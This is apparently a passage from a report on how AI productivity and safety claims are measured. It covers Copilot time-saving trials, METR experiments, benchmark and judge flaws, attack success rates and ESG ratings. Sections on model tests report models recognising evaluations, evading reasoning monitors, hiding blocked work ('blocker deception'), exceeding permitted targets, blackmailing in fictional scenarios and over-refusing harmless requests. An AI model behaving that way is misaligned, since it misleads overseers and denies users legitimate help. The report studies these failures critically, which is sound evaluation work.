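Copilot did well on summaries in both the diaries and the timed tasks. For data analysis, staff reported large savings, but the Copilot users whom the department watched were slower and less accurate. Only a few people did each timed task, so differences in skill could explain some of these results, and the tasks in the diaries were probably longer. But the email result is still a reason for caution, because the average saving that staff reported was longer than the whole task took in the test.

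Microsoft's dashboard recorded an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per working day for each licence holder in the department. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. This is possible for a summary of a long meeting but not for most emails.

The department "did not find evidence" that the time savings had improved productivity. This is only weak evidence that Copilot doesn't improve productivity, because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. It interviewed six colleagues without licences, who hadn't noticed any improvement, but six people are unlikely to notice a gain of a few per cent. Some users told interviewers that they spent the saved time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for staff but won't show up in the department's output.

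### Comparing users with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users, adjusting for differences such as grade, type of job and keenness on AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This figure may be an average per task rather than a daily total, since DWP also gives savings of 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 for writing emails.

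A comparison group removes part of the problem, because DWP didn't have to ask people to imagine working without Copilot. But the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. DWP warns that they may have been more motivated or better with technology, and that it had no data from before the trial. If they were already quicker at emails, that difference would look like an effect of Copilot.

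HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, avoided this by allocating 3,000 licences at random. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, staff reported saving 2–3% of their working week, or about 60 minutes. That is 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure. HMRC had already adjusted the estimate for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. Random allocation stops enthusiasts from getting all the licences, but it doesn't make people's estimates of their own time more accurate.

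### The NHS figure of 43 minutes

In October 2025 the UK government announced the results of a Copilot trial with more than 30,000 staff in 90 NHS organisations. The press release, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, gives a possible saving of 43 minutes per person per day "or more", which it converts to five weeks a year. That conversion is only correct if staff save 43 minutes on all 260 weekdays of the year, with no days off for holidays.

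The press release doesn't explain where the 43 minutes came from. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) adds that participants estimated their own savings. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, relying on a *Private Eye* report about a freedom of information request, says the figure came from 86 case studies that participating organisations had put forward as successes. It also says that another part of the same evaluation gives the number of case studies as 69. Eighty-six people would be about one in 350 of those in the trial.

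Office Watch also reports that the consultancy Accenture, which sells Copilot projects to the government, wrote the evaluation, and that the document contains two lower estimates, 33 minutes a day and four hours a month. This is a second-hand account, so some of the details may be wrong. In its press release, the government predicted that a full roll-out would save up to 400,000 hours a month, and it based its estimate of the money saved on 100,000 users. If the hours are for the same 100,000 users, each would save up to four hours a month, or about 11 minutes per working day, which matches the lowest estimate. At 43 minutes a day, they would save about 1.5 million hours a month.

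Parts of the 400,000 hours also look like assumptions multiplied by large numbers. The press release attributes 83,333 hours a month to note-taking, which is exactly five minutes for each of the million online meetings the NHS holds. The 271,000 hours for email is about 95 seconds for each of 10.3 million messages. These may be reasonable guesses, but nobody could have observed the totals in a trial of 30,000 people.

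### Multiplying by headcount

The 43-minute figure appeared again in June 2026, when the NHS announced that it would give Copilot to 505,000 staff. According to NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, the trial had shown that a full roll-out could save "millions of hours" a month. Eight months earlier, the claim based on the same trial was up to 400,000 hours a month. Office Watch puts the value of the deal at about £120 million, and The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* notes that the method behind the 43-minute figure was still unpublished.

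A small error per person becomes very large at this scale. Over 21 working days, one minute a day for 505,000 people is:

505,000 × 1 × 21 ÷ 60 ≈ 177,000 hours a month

The table applies each trial's estimate to the same 505,000 people, and assumes that all of them use Copilot every working day.

| Trial | Minutes saved a day | Where the figure came from | Hours a month for 505,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
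| NHS | 43 | Staff estimates, reportedly from 86 chosen case studies | 7.6 million |
| Cross-government | 26 | Staff estimates, no comparison group | 4.6 million |
| DWP | 19 | Staff estimates, compared with non-users | 3.4 million |
| HMRC | 12 | Staff estimates, licences allocated at random | 2.1 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by 5.5 million hours a month, the working time of about 35,000 full-time staff. The estimates also get smaller as the methods get better, as one would expect if weak methods exaggerate the benefit. But four trials of different people doing different work can't prove that they do.

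Even the lowest figure, 12 minutes a day, might justify the purchase. The deal costs about £240 per person, so a nurse or clerk who really saved that much time would repay it within months, as long as the NHS could put the time to use. The NHS probably didn't need the 43-minute figure to justify buying Copilot, but the figure matters to anyone who plans staffing or budgets on the assumption that 7.6 million hours will be saved.

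### The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, published a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies that reviews the evidence on AI and productivity in the British public sector. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), an article by one of the institute's directors, explains why this matters for public spending. Government estimates of the potential savings and productivity benefits run as high as £45 billion a year.

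The institute found that most studies measure time or cost and don't examine whether services improved. It also criticised surveys that ask people to estimate the time they saved but don't let them report that a task took longer. Parker doesn't name any faulty studies, but the 26-minute survey had this flaw. The Department for Business and Trade's diaries avoided it because staff gave separate times for a task with and without Copilot. In a few entries, the task took longer with Copilot.

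Critics also say that studies rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology, that AI companies shape much of the research and how others present it, and that positive results get the headlines. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reports concern that civil servants now have tools that automate the current ways of estimating productivity. If these methods exaggerate the benefit, the tools will repeat the exaggeration across many departments.

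The institute recommends publishing ranges instead of single figures and checking people's estimates against observed work. If the account of the Accenture evaluation is right, the NHS range would have been "12 to 43 minutes a day, depending on the method". That would have made a much less attractive headline, but ministers would have seen how uncertain the saving was.

### METR's experiments with software developers

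Some of the most careful timing of AI-assisted work involves programmers, whose own estimates of the time they save are high. In a British government trial of AI coding assistants, the average estimate was 56 minutes a day. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* quotes warnings from the trial report that people may have been too optimistic and that savings on different tasks might overlap. For example, a programmer who saves 20 minutes on writing and testing a piece of code might enter the same 20 minutes under both tasks.

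METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised experiment with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Developers listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. The tasks done without AI show how long such work takes, so nobody has to guess. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR also found that developers' estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable, and some developers still report very large gains.

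The tools improved quickly, so METR began a second experiment in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

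Both intervals in the second study include zero, so chance could explain the apparent gains. METR calls the data unreliable because the experiment lost the people and tasks that would have shown the largest savings, and it doesn't conclude that AI had no effect. It thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before.

Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because the same work would take 20 hours by hand.

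An experiment can miss much of the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't change the rest, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment covers only seven tasks. These take 70 hours by hand and 54 with AI, so the measured saving is only 23%.

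Other problems affected the timing. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent finished the job, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. If developers gave up on the longest tasks, the ones they did finish would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Selection effects lower METR's estimate but probably raise those in the British surveys. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, about 35% of the volunteers returned a diary, compared with about 18% of the randomly chosen participants. If people who found Copilot useless were less likely to return one, the average saving would be too high. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, which is some evidence against a large bias, but it didn't publish the same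 comparison for time saved.

A reader therefore can't correct every figure by reducing it. It is more useful to ask who is missing from the data, and whether AI would have helped them more or less than the people who stayed. METR's plans include running shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning fixed tasks so that developers can't withhold the ones they dread doing by hand. It also published the data from both studies, so other researchers can test its explanation.

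### Quality, checking and harm

Even a perfectly timed saving covers only part of what AI does to someone's work. Suppose Copilot saves a hospital clerk 20 minutes on drafting a letter. The clerk spends 6 minutes checking it. One letter in 20 still contains an error that takes a colleague two hours to sort out, which is another 6 minutes per letter on average:

net saving = 20 − 6 − 6 = 8 minutes

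A clerk who answers a survey will probably remember the 20 minutes and perhaps the 6 minutes of checking, but someone else deals with the errors. If the wrong letter leads a patient to miss an appointment or take the wrong dose, no count of minutes will include that harm.

The time staff spend checking AI output varies a lot. In the diaries, staff spent less time checking in 51% of the emails they wrote with Copilot, but more in 30% of the presentations. They may have spent less time on emails because Copilot makes fewer mistakes in them, or because they trust it too much. About a fifth of the respondents had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, and another 11% weren't sure. Parker's institute also found that some social workers who use AI to transcribe conversations spent much longer than others checking the transcripts.

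The easiest way to increase the time saved is to check less. The retailer's recruiters who approve 300 rejections an hour would report a large time saving, but the applicants they wrongly rejected would bear the harm. Minutes saved are therefore a poor sign of responsible adoption unless the organisation also publishes error rates for the same work. In the Department for Business and Trade's test, slides took nearly eight minutes less with Copilot, but their accuracy fell from 5 out of 5 to 1.5.

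How organisations use the saved time also matters. Social workers told the institute that less paperwork could leave more time for the people they look after, but some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Higher caseloads could count as a productivity gain at first, then become a loss if stressed social workers leave.

Companies report a similar gap between individual gains and business results. FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey on the state of AI said AI had improved individual productivity, but only 37% attributed any effect on operating profit to it. Both figures are respondents' opinions, and the gap could mean that individuals overestimate their gains, that companies don't turn saved time into more or better work, or that the profits will take longer to arrive. To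 find out which, a company would have to track what people did with the time they saved, which the Government Digital Service found its trial couldn't identify.

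## Safety and fairness scores from model tests

Developers can test an AI model directly and record its answers. They do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They publish many of the results in a system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. These scores look like the most scientific figures in responsible AI reporting, and some are, but they all depend on who chose the questions, who marked the answers and which version of the model answered.

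### From a prompt to a published rate

Suppose a developer wants to show that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Its staff collect 1,000 such requests, send them to the chatbot, and have a judge mark each answer safe or unsafe. The judge is often another AI model, because human review is slow and expensive. If the judge marks 980 answers safe, the developer publishes a safety score of 98%.

Easy requests and a lenient judge both raise the rate at which a model is scored as refusing harmful requests. A chatbot that refused everything would score 100% but be useless. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that models with higher scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of whether they answer harmless ones. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a figure for how often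 the model refuses harmless requests.

The refusal rate also depends on which safeguards are switched on. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 with requests for help evading biosecurity screening. The model itself can refuse such requests, and separate filters can also block them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early variant rarely refused when the filters were off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. With all the normal safeguards on, every variant refused every request. A refusal rate of 100% would have been accurate for customers, who get the filters too, but it would have hidden the early variant's weakness.

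When OpenAI launched the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in September, it called Astra its "most aligned model", meaning roughly the one that best does what people intend. It supported this claim with a test it had built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The test checks whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases.

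The comparison leaves out the number of attempts. If there were 100, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, by the rule of thumb applied to Microsoft's image tests. It is also unclear whether Astra, like Sol, ran without production safeguards, and how closely the test resembled Astra's training, since a model trained on similar cases may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more cautious. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added a note on how the test related to the model's training, and acknowledged that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This fairly describes what a 0% result supports, but far more people will have seen the launch announcement than the change log.

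### Faults in 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed whether benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, measure what they are meant to measure (their construct validity). They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. An AI model screened out papers that didn't fit, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each one, an expert answered questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how its tasks were chosen and scored, and what evidence its creators gave.

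| Weakness | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The creators don't define what they are measuring | 22% |
| They define it, but people disagree about the definition | 37% |
| It doesn't use complete real-world tasks | More than 90% |
| The creators chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain | At least 27% |
| They compare models without statistical tests or margins of error | 84% |
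| They give no evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 47% |

For the second row, Bean and colleagues report that 47.8% of the benchmarks that had a definition at all had a contested one. Later in the paper they apply the same figure to all benchmarks, for which the correct share is about 37%.

The percentages are also approximate, because the experts didn't always agree. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Only about 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment, so the review mostly covers tests of skills such as reasoning and coding. Safety tests may well be less clearly defined, since Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks for measuring contested ideas such as "harmlessness".

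Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 81% tested only for known risks, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. On a pass-or-fail test, a model that tells one offensive joke gets the same score as a model that gives one set of working instructions for a weapon.

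A refusal rate also gives no idea of how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

expected rate of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

The table applies this to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The shares of real requests come from a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. (Two of the results in the original paper don't follow from its own formula, so the last column is a fresh calculation.)

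| Type of request | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real requests | Expected harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | About 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | About 9,000 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the last column varies by a factor of about 800. Its figures are rough estimates because real requests are probably milder than test prompts. They also don't measure severity, and 11 answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 about sex. Readers would see none of this if a developer published only an average refusal rate.

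### Judges and scoring rules

An AI judge can make mistakes, so researchers compare its marks with those of other judges. Simple agreement can be misleading because two judges who each mark 90% of answers safe at random will agree on about 82% of them by chance. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) looked at 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that allowed for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field could be lower.

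A scoring rule can also reward a model that makes no judgements at all. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches 100% of the unsafe records and is right 52.7% of the time:

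F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran the test on 21 real models and found that five scored below 0.69, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A buyer comparing F1 scores could therefore choose a program that prints the same word every time over one of those five.

### Attack success rates

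Many safety tests include deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" for ordinary use on the AILuminate benchmark, but every model did worse when testers used hostile prompts.

Companies use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a fix worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are often meaningless. They say two rates can be compared only if both accurately estimate the same thing. In published research on AI attacks, they found comparisons much like comparing the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after an old one. All six researchers worked at Microsoft when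 they wrote the paper, and Microsoft publishes its own red team figures.

The most common cause is a difference in the number of tries. Chatbots can give a different answer each time, and many researchers count an attack as successful if any one of several tries works. If each try has a chance *p* of succeeding, and testers make *K* tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 2% of tries for every prompt in the test.

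| Tries per prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 392 | Almost 100% |

The model is the same in every row, so a company that cut its testing from 50 tries to ten could announce that attack success had fallen from 64% to 18%. Each rate is correct. The first is a reasonable guide to what happens when a careless user asks once, and the third to what happens when a determined attacker keeps trying. Readers need to know the number of tries to tell which situation a figure describes.

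One study reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, and concluded that its own was more effective. But it allowed its method 392 tries per prompt and counted only one final answer for the older one. The new method may be better, but this comparison can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the undisguised prompts from another study on one of the safest models in that study. The original test had found 31% success with a single try. With 50 tries and a setting that makes answers more varied, the rate was 83%, higher than the original study had found for most of its sophisticated attacks on the same model.

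Errors by the judge can create a difference between two equally safe models:

measured rate = share of real successes the judge catches × true rate + share of safe answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of the real successes against the first model and wrongly flagged 16% of its safe answers, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% for the second. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Developers would have to check the judge's mistakes separately for each model, which researchers rarely do.

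Some prompts in safety tests may not be harmful. One study tested models with 160 prompts meant to break AI companies' rules, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. A model that helpfully answered all ten would still look very unsafe on this test.

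This criticism applies to rates and comparisons. Attacking a model is still a good way to find out what can go wrong with it, and a company doesn't need to calculate a rate to publish the weaknesses its testers found and fixed.

### Safety scores that track general ability

Some safety scores improve whenever models become more capable overall. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this by giving 26 chat models a general capability score, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and calculating its correlation with each safety score. The correlation is 1 if two scores rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

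| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
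| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |

A company could train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and a company can do it without intending to deceive anyone. In the bottom rows, by contrast, the more capable models behaved worse. General ability seems to determine whether a model knows the right answer to a moral question, but not whether it acts on that answer.

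The models in that study are now very old, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current ones. Later work supports the general point but complicates it. Desai and colleagues found that scores on several kinds of safety test, including ethics, bias and privacy, were more closely related to capability scores than to scores on other tests of the same kind. Tests meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. The marking method also affected the rankings, since tests marked by an AI judge ranked models similarly even when they covered different subjects.

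BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report for a commercial model. It includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, after a text that says only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model might answer "John" because it is sexist or because it misread the text. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A rising score could therefore mean that the model reads better, so it can't replace evidence such as impact ratios from a tool's actual decisions.

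For agents, the link between capability and safety varies from test to test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' inclination towards dangerous actions, found almost no correlation (about 0.10). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, notes that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own in several of them. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios.

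Wang and colleagues also compared how 18 models ranked on three agent-safety tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came top on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. It came second from bottom on resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. When it had to judge records of other agents' work, it recognised only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect a lack of ability, because the score measures how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B also had the second-lowest score of the 18 on a test of graduate-level science.

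Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability. Developers could similarly show how a new model's safety score compares with those of other models of similar capability.

### The shortage of shared tests

Outsiders can compare models most easily when developers run the same tests. Stanford HAI checked which test results developers had reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large. It looked for results on nine benchmarks of general capability and nine of responsible AI, or 63 possible results of each kind. Developers had reported 36 of the capability results but only five of the responsible AI results, three of which were for Claude Opus 4.5.

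The table counts only tests that several developers could have in common, so a developer with 50 private tests and no shared ones gets an empty column. Stanford HAI warns against concluding from the table that developers ignore safety, because they also run their own evaluations, attack their own models and test the models' alignment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, has more than 70 pages, including sections on jailbreaks, deception and mental health, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

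The empty column still makes it hard for buyers to compare models. If one company reports a 98% refusal rate on its own prompts and another reports 95% on different ones, buyers can't tell which model refuses more. But filling in the table would help only if the shared tests were good, and one of the nine, BBQ, is questionable.

### When a model recognises the test

AI models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Developers look for signs of this detection in a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes remarks that a task looks like an evaluation or attempts to work out how it will be graded. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a finding in OpenAI's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested.

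This can distort a score even if the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't change. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests and 10% of the rest. If it recognises 30% of the tests, the developer will measure:

(0.3 × 1%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 7.3%

If the next model behaves the same way but recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The developer would seem to have cut misbehaviour by more than half, while both models would misbehave with customers at a rate of 10%.

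Nobody knows how much test recognition affects GPT-6.2 Astra's scores. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, which could mean that nothing had changed or that better test recognition was hiding slightly worse behaviour. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so that reasoning may have become less useful as evidence.

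OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting both good and bad results for its new models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce it.

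Unfavourable results like these are more believable than favourable ones, because a company has no obvious reason to invent them. They also make the favourable results in the same document somewhat more credible. But OpenAI chose which tests to run and publish, so it could have left out worse results.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

Companies also combine many test results into one judgement about risk. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR, the research organisation that timed software developers, published a review of Anthropic's claim in October.

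METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, so the company could truthfully tell customers that an outside evaluator agreed with it. But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

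Whether a low-risk finding applies to later models depends on why the tested model is safe. If its training gave it good aims, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too. If it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each improvement in capability weakens the case for safety. A low-risk finding from July 2026 is therefore poor evidence about a stronger model released a year later.

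METR could also see material that the public couldn't. For an earlier review, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In the October review, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

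## ESG ratings and ratings of AI companies

METR examined one company's claim in depth, while other outsiders score many AI companies at once, mostly from what the companies publish about themselves. Such ratings are new for AI, but investors have used ESG ratings for decades. These score a company's environmental, social and governance conduct, such as how much it pollutes, how it treats its staff and how its board supervises its managers. The first ESG rating agency opened in 1983, and by 2020 investors with more than $100 trillion had promised to take ESG information into account.

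ESG agencies have much the same problem as anyone who rates responsible AI. They judge conduct that happens inside companies, and companies have a lot of freedom over what they report. Outside scoring has an advantage over the maturity scores that firms give themselves, but if outsiders could measure this conduct well, their scores for the same company should agree.

### Six ratings of the same 924 companies

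*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 ESG ratings of six leading agencies, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global, for 924 companies that all six had rated. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99. Agreement among all six agencies was 0.55 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 on this measure and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

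The agencies agreed most about environmental conduct, with an average correlation of 0.53, and least about governance, at 0.30. The low agreement on governance is a bad sign for ratings of AI companies, because responsible AI programmes consist largely of policies, reviews and oversight, which are much closer to governance than to pollution.

Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three causes. Agencies may cover different subjects (scope), use different evidence for the same subject (measurement), or give the subjects different importance (weight). In an invented example, Rater A gives a company 80 out of 100 for emissions and 60 for its treatment of staff, which it judges by how many people leave, and averages the two scores to get 70. The table shows Rater B's method changing one step at a time.

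| Rater B's method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Rater A | (80 + 60) / 2 | 70 |
| Scope: also covers lobbying, and gives it 20 | (80 + 60 + 20) / 3 | 53.3 |
| Measurement: judges treatment of staff by court cases, and gives it 30 | (80 + 30 + 20) / 3 | 43.3 |
| Weight: counts lobbying as half the total | 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 | 37.5 |

An investor would see scores of 70 and 37.5 for the same company, though neither rater has made a mistake. Scope causes the largest drop here only because Rater B added lobbying before switching to court cases. In the reverse order, measurement would account for 15 points and scope for about 12.

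To find out why real ESG ratings disagree, Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined them. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. They grouped the indicators by hand, but an alternative set of categories, a second way of splitting the disagreement and data from 2017 all supported the result.

Differences in weights are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix, because an investor can recalculate the scores with any weights, but doing so would remove very little of it. Differences in measurement are much harder to fix because most agencies don't share their raw data. Measurement also seems to depend partly on who is doing the rating. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others, and this "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category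 scores. An analyst who already admires a company may judge its staff policy more favourably.

### When companies publish more

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?*, found that greater ESG disclosure led to more disagreement among raters, rather than less. They checked this by following the same firms over time and by looking at what happened when disclosure became mandatory. The mandatory cases matter because firms with unusual or controversial records might choose to publish more, which would make disclosure look like the cause of the disagreement.

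Raters may agree more when they have little information about a company because they fall back on similar guesses, such as the industry average. Once a company reports that 3% of its staff were injured at work, each rater has to decide whether that figure is good. One might compare it with the company's competitors and another with the previous year.

Christensen and colleagues also found that raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. It is easier for two raters to agree on whether a company has a safety policy than on whether its workplaces are safe. If AI companies replaced their review counts with figures on harm, their ratings might therefore diverge more, at least at first. That would still be an improvement, because agreement is of little use if raters agree only on which companies have written policies.

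Companies can also influence a rating through selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable figures and withholding unfavourable ones. For example, a company that causes ten kinds of pollution could publish figures for the eight mildest, which together do 20% of the damage. It could then claim to disclose 80% of its impacts.

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied selective disclosure in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, using data from 2004 to 2007 on 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries. Companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. Heavy polluters have the most to hide, but campaigners and journalists also watch them most closely, so a flattering report is more likely to backfire.

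This is a correlation, so other differences between companies could explain some of it. But it fits what happened in New York, where few people were checking and some employers paid for bias audits and kept them private. By the same reasoning, a famous AI developer may be less able to hide a bad result than an insurer using a little-known claims tool.

### Ratings rewritten after the fact

Rating agencies can also change their scores for past years. Many researchers use the database of the agency Refinitiv. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared a copy downloaded in September 2018 with another from September 2020 and found that Refinitiv had rewritten scores for earlier years, which should have been the same in both. Liang (2021), in *Discussion of “Rewriting History II”*, a response to the study, notes that scores had fallen for 87% of the observations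 and that Refinitiv often made such changes without announcing them.

In the rewritten data, companies with higher ESG scores had done better on the stock market, but Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found no such link in the original data. An investor who tested a strategy on the 2020 copy might see a profit that nobody could have made using the scores available at the time.

An agency may have good reasons to revise old scores, such as correcting an error, and the OECD has been re-sorting its old AI incidents for a good reason too. But a reader who wants to know whether a company has improved needs both the old and revised scores, with dates. Otherwise, they may mistake a change in the agency's method for a trend in the company's performance.

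### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

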